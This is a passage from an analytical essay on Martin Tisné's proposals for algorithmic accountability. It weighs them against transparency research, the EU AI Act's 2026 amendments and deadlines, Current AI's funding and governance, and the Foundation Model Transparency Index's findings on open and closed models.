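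This answers part of the objection but weakens the bill, because a community that manages its own data can't fine a company. A better reply is probably that legislators could replace "public interest" with specific duties, and most of Tisné's provisions can stand without the phrase.

### Seeing an algorithm and governing it

Ananny and Crawford make a different criticism in *Seeing without knowing*, where they question whether looking inside an algorithm is ever enough to hold it to account. They argue that people tend to equate seeing a system with understanding it and being able to govern it. Tisné agrees that transparency isn't enough, and his bill covers effects and sanctions as well as code. But the criticism still applies to the part of the bill that opens up source code. Critics of CivicScape's policing software, for example, couldn't evaluate it from the source code alone.

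In a 2023 review for OGP, Valderrama and colleagues concluded that little was known about what algorithmic transparency achieves. They started with more than 6,000 publications and kept 41.

They found better evidence that the information is hard to get. One researcher gathered 73 American freedom-of-information requests that mentioned algorithms or source code, and agencies had supplied the algorithm or code in only 21 cases. Two others sent 42 requests about six government programs and received both the algorithm and substantial detail on its development for only one program. In Brazil, 14 cities told researchers that they used facial recognition to police discounted bus travel, but only six answered the full questionnaire.

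Most of the experiments Valderrama and colleagues reviewed measured whether people trust a system more when they know more about it. A survey of 897 Dutch people found that explanations increased trust in automated visa and welfare fraud decisions. In another experiment, people sorting film reviews trusted a program less when it showed its reasoning, mainly when it was right, and they made more mistakes. Neither result is much evidence about accountability, because people ought to trust an unfair algorithm less after learning how it works.

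The most encouraging case is a 2018 audit in which two outside researchers showed that three companies' facial analysis software often misclassified darker-skinned women. About a year later, the companies' error rates for these women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while two companies that the audit hadn't covered did much worse. This doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement, but it suggests that publicity can lead a company to fix its software without any legal sanction when it has customers to lose, which an agency that allocates benefits does not.

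Valderrama and colleagues also describe two American cities whose experience supports Tisné's emphasis on public influence. New York published a list of its agencies' algorithms with little public involvement, and the list soon went out of date. Seattle requires public comment and a city council vote before an agency acquires surveillance technology, followed by regular reports on its effects on different groups. Seattle's process is close to what Tisné wanted, but the evidence is one scholar's comparison. The review found no studies of what audits or impact assessments achieve in the public sector, and no reported case of people using published information to cheat a government algorithm, a common argument for secrecy.

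Most of the disclosure schemes in the review were voluntary or poorly enforced. We can therefore learn little from the research about Tisné's proposal, which combines disclosure with public influence and penalties.

### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is probably the closest existing law to Tisné's bill. It imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk uses of AI, which include education, employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The Act lists these uses in advance, whereas Tisné wanted uses to be classified as high-risk based on evidence of unequal effects.

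The Act provides part of his first element, transparency. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Before they use a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies will have to assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups it may harm. They will have to send the results to a regulator. Public bodies will also have to put a summary in a public EU database, but nobody will have to publish the whole assessment.

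In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Organisations may now reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the AI Office will write a questionnaire to help them. Canada already uses a questionnaire for its algorithmic impact assessments, which critics quoted by Valderrama and colleagues call a shallow form of accountability. The Omnibus also weakened the registration rules. If a company decides that its system isn't high-risk despite falling in a listed field, it must still register the system but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. The public can't request the full reasoning, as regulators can.

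The Act's provisions on Tisné's second element are strongest for individuals. Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant will be able to ask the university to explain AI's role in its decision, even if a human made the final choice. Anyone, including an organisation, can complain to a regulator. But the Act doesn't require the university to consult students before it starts using the system or to open up the data or source code, and it gives a student group no right to see how the algorithm weighted addresses.

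The Act goes furthest beyond Tisné's outline in its sanctions. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). When the AI Office rules against a company over an AI system that the Office supervises, it must publish the company's name and the penalty.

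The Act therefore sends most of the detailed information to regulators rather than the public. That isn't necessarily a weakness, since Fox thought the most meaningful answers came from bodies that can investigate and produce new information as well as release what already exists. But much depends on the regulators, and many countries have been slow to set theirs up. The deadline was August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still expected most of them to be late.

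The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing these delays and missing technical standards. The rules for education, employment and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public university that already ranks applicants by algorithm could therefore have until that date to comply.

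## 2023–2026: Public-interest AI and the case for openness

While the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, Tisné went back to building institutions. In November 2023 he became chief executive of the AI Collaborative, according to his biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. The AI Collaborative is part of Omidyar Network, which had also funded much of his earlier work. France then made him its envoy for public-interest AI at the AI Action Summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025. Public-interest AI is AI built and governed to serve the public's needs, not only commercial ones.

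At the summit Tisné launched Current AI, which makes grants for public-interest AI. It started with $400 million and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, as Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. The main funders were the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur, Ford and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. When he founded Current AI, Tisné ran one of these funders and was an envoy for another.

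The launch announcement, the MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists three aims:

- Data: wider access to valuable local datasets in fields such as health care, education and the media.
- Openness: open standards and tools that keep AI accessible and adaptable.
- Accountability: frameworks for transparency, auditing and "public engagement".

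The MacArthur Foundation calls the last of these public "oversight" on its own website. A company can engage the public by holding a consultation and ignoring the answers, but oversight implies some power to check what the company does.

Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public-interest AI was data, not computing power. Governments hold much of the data that could help researchers cure cancer or help people analyse public policy, but the public can't easily access it. He also wanted to support small models for specific uses, partly because developers can more easily make sure these models don't discriminate. His argument about data resembles the one he made in 2015, but he now mostly has AI developers in mind rather than journalists and civil society groups.

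Current AI has been slow to raise and spend money. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that total commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026 and that the organisation had only just started spending. Pledges had apparently grown little in 17 months, and Current AI would need roughly $2.1 billion more by early 2030 to reach its goal. Part of the delay came from setting up the organisation. Posts that Tisné shared on the social network Bluesky show that Current AI announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive that July. Ayah Bdeir, who used to run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, now has the job. She wants a "public option" for AI that is free to everyone, like the World Wide Web. Any accountability grants are very unlikely to have produced results yet, so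 Current AI's own structure is the best evidence of how it approaches accountability.

### Who takes part and who checks

Governments and civil society groups run OGP together, whereas Current AI's core partners at launch were its main funders. Current AI also had nine country partners, including France, Chile, Kenya and Morocco, and 11 "champions", all founders, investors or executives. The champions included the heads of the AI companies Mistral and Hugging Face, and Reid Hoffman, who had helped pay for the 2017 fund on AI ethics. The launch list includes no campaign groups, trade unions or representatives of people harmed by AI, but it doesn't show who decides on grants.

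Governments promise less to Current AI than to OGP. Ahead of the summit, eight governments pledged "to advance inclusive AI development that serves diverse communities", with no deadline or measure of success. Morocco's digital minister went further in July 2025 and signed a memorandum of understanding with Current AI, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Joins Global Ethical AI Initiative Through Partnership with Current AI* (2025). Current AI's launch announcement contains nothing like OGP's eligibility test or outside reviewers.

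Tisné doesn't make this comparison in the announcement or in his interview with Kahn, and it is a little unfair. OGP exists to change what governments do, whereas Current AI is a funder and needs checks on its grants more than on its members. But a government could still cite the partnership as proof of a responsible AI policy without changing how its own ministries use AI, which would be a version of the "open washing" that campaigners feared in OGP.

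Google's money raises a more serious problem. Current AI intends to support audits of AI models, and Google makes some of the most widely used ones. An auditor who hopes for a second grant therefore has a reason to avoid investigating Google. When asked about the backers, Bdeir answers, "They're not investors, they're funders", which Stanciuc takes to mean that they don't expect a financial return. But funders can still have influence, because they can decide not to give again. Companies can also benefit without a financial return, since Google is as free as a university to train its models on open datasets.

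Tisné is used to working alongside these companies. He sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, which brings technology companies and civil society groups together, and its *Our Team* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as fellow members. There is a case for this approach, since the companies have money and expertise that a public alternative needs. OGP has a similar conflict of interest because the governments it reviews help to run it, but it relies on its Independent Reporting Mechanism to publish criticism of them. Current AI could follow this example by keeping company funders out of decisions about audits and publishing its reasons for each grant, which would be a much better reply than Bdeir's.

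### A stack that countries can share

Tisné made his fullest case for openness in February 2026, before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, in an essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026). The title refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that tried to stay neutral in the Cold War. Tisné argues that only the United States and China can hope to control the whole AI "stack", the set of components behind an AI application. He divides it into four layers:

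1. Infrastructure, meaning chips and the cloud platforms that use them.
2. Models, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and the tools for running them.
3. Data, which developers use to train and run the models.
4. Applications, the products that people actually use.

Tisné defines open AI models as those that are "freely available to use, study, modify and share". He thinks they make a country more resilient, because its AI no longer depends on a few companies' choices. If a health ministry runs its appointment system on a closed American model, for example, the company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. If the ministry had downloaded an open model instead, it could keep running its copy whatever the developer did, though it would still need chips from abroad, as Tisné accepts. He advises governments to work out which parts of the AI stack they must control, which they can safely buy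 from foreign suppliers and which they should make open.

Tisné thinks governments pay too much attention to building data centres and too little to the data that goes into them. By his figures, the computing performance a given sum buys has doubled roughly every two years for a decade, whereas ways of sharing data safely have hardly improved. He gives the example of a model that helps find a cure for breast cancer, which would need records of how patients fared and probably their genetic data. Patients would want to know that nobody could use these records against them when they applied for insurance, a mortgage or a job. Genetic data also reveals things about relatives who never agreed to share it, which is the sort of collective harm his 2020 bill addressed. His 2026 essay calls for investment in trustworthy data sharing but proposes no such law.

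In this essay, Tisné supports openness mainly as a way to make countries more independent. He also wants ordinary users to have the control over their data that technology companies already give business customers. But he doesn't say how someone could challenge a government that uses its resilient, open AI to refuse her a benefit. The essay is partly a pitch for Current AI. Tisné names it as one of the platforms that can bring countries together and says it needs more resources.

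Tisné writes that a state can exercise sovereignty by opening a market, "like the UK did with open data and open banking". Open data is an awkward example, because he had written a decade earlier that the armchair auditors whom the British government expected to scrutinise its data never appeared. Companies may still have built useful products on the data, however.

Open banking fits his argument better, but it depended on compulsion. In 2017 the UK's competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other firms through standard interfaces. The banks would probably not have done this voluntarily, since it helped their competitors. To open up AI in the same way, a government would have to impose requirements on companies, such as letting users move their chat histories to a rival. Open banking is therefore a better precedent for Tisné's 2020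 bill than for a partnership that companies join by choice.

### How interchangeable are AI models?

Much of the essay depends on the claim that AI models are becoming commodities, products so similar that buyers can choose on price. Tisné grants that there are "important differences at the frontier", but thinks that for most public-interest uses the application matters more than the model. If he is right, countries lose little by relying on open models.

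The figures for late 2026 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mostly support him. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and used to employ Bdeir, but the report relies largely on measurements by outside testers. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and open models held the next four. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much.

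Mozilla also estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, which rates models by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with this lead they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla found that both kinds could do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

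An office that wants to sort letters or answer routine questions therefore gives up little by choosing an open model. A four-month lag matters more to a government defending its networks against attackers who have the newest systems. Stanciuc gives the example of an Indian farmer who photographs a dying plant and whose language today's AI handles poorly. A model's good overall score may be little use to that farmer, which supports Tisné's view that the money should go into data.

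The commodity argument also has a weakness on the supply side. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names Meta, which is American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are Chinese, among the most influential developers of open models. A country that wants to be independent of the United States and China can keep its copies of these companies' models, but it depends on the same companies for the next versions.

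### Open models, closed companies

Openness helps with transparency, the first element of hard accountability in Tisné's 2020 essay, but does much less for public input and sanctions. If a labour office used an open model to summarise the files of unemployed people, researchers could download the same model, change the sex or age in a file and see whether the summary changed. With a closed model, they might not know which version the office was using. But even with an open model, they would still need the office's instructions to staff, and they couldn't make the developer explain the result or fix it.

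Openness doesn't fully deliver transparency either. Developers of "open" models usually release the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) but not the training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fuller openness is possible, at least with public money. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model along with its data and training code.

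The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about their models. Its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, as well as the model itself and its use and effects. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers collected information on the other six, using AI agents to help find documents, and gave companies a chance to clarify. The process took a year.

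The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but these figures are hard to compare. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new method that let companies add information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the 2025 decline was real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%.

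The five companies with open models averaged about 50 points on the published scores, compared with about 35 for the eight with closed models. Without IBM, the open group's average drops to about 39. DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models. Stanford CRFM concludes that openness correlates with transparency but "isn't sufficient for" it.

This index is AI's closest equivalent to the Aid Transparency Index, although Tisné doesn't compare them in his essay. Both can rank organisations that would prefer to be left out. But AI companies have no common publishing format like the one for aid, so researchers must search for information one company at a time. Neither index measures conduct, so an AI company could get a top score by disclosing everything and still build a harmful product.

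As with aid donors, scores seem to depend heavily on whether leaders care. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the results to individual companies' priorities rather than industry-wide pressure. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, possibly because their customers ask for documentation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. An index may have more effect when lawmakers use it, and the researchers say the first edition influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models.

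### Deciding before buying

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) puts much more weight on who takes part in decisions about AI. Its 2026 essay *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* argues that the people whom AI affects should help decide how society uses it. "Ownership" here means having a say in those decisions, not having a copy of the model. OGP thinks even Europe's data and AI laws miss this point. It wants governments to set up safeguards and public participation before they buy AI systems, because changes get much harder once a supplier has locked them in.

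Like OGP, Tisné worries about lock-in and fears that a few companies will hold too much power. But in his essay he presents governments mostly as customers who need protection from technology companies, whereas OGP's examples of harm are governments' own systems: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients; the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades in 2020; and Dutch fraud-detection software. More national independence probably would not have prevented any of these harms, because the governments were already in charge.

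OGP also draws a lesson from social media, where early choices that nobody regulated in time became very difficult to reverse. As the Paris summit opened, Tisné had asked on Bluesky what people would have done differently in 2010 had they known how social media would affect democracy. In February 2026, he discussed social media regulation, open data, data stewardship and methods of accountability in *Window of Opportunity* (2026), a Delhi podcast from the Centre for Communication Governance.

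The Open Government Partnership cites three members as evidence that participation can work. The Dominican Republic is writing an AI ethics code with civil society groups and technologists, Colombia is drafting a bill through a similar dialogue, and Nigeria has committed to a national policy on the ethical use of new technologies. All three efforts are at an early stage, so they are better evidence that governments will invite people to take part than that participation has changed how a government uses AI.
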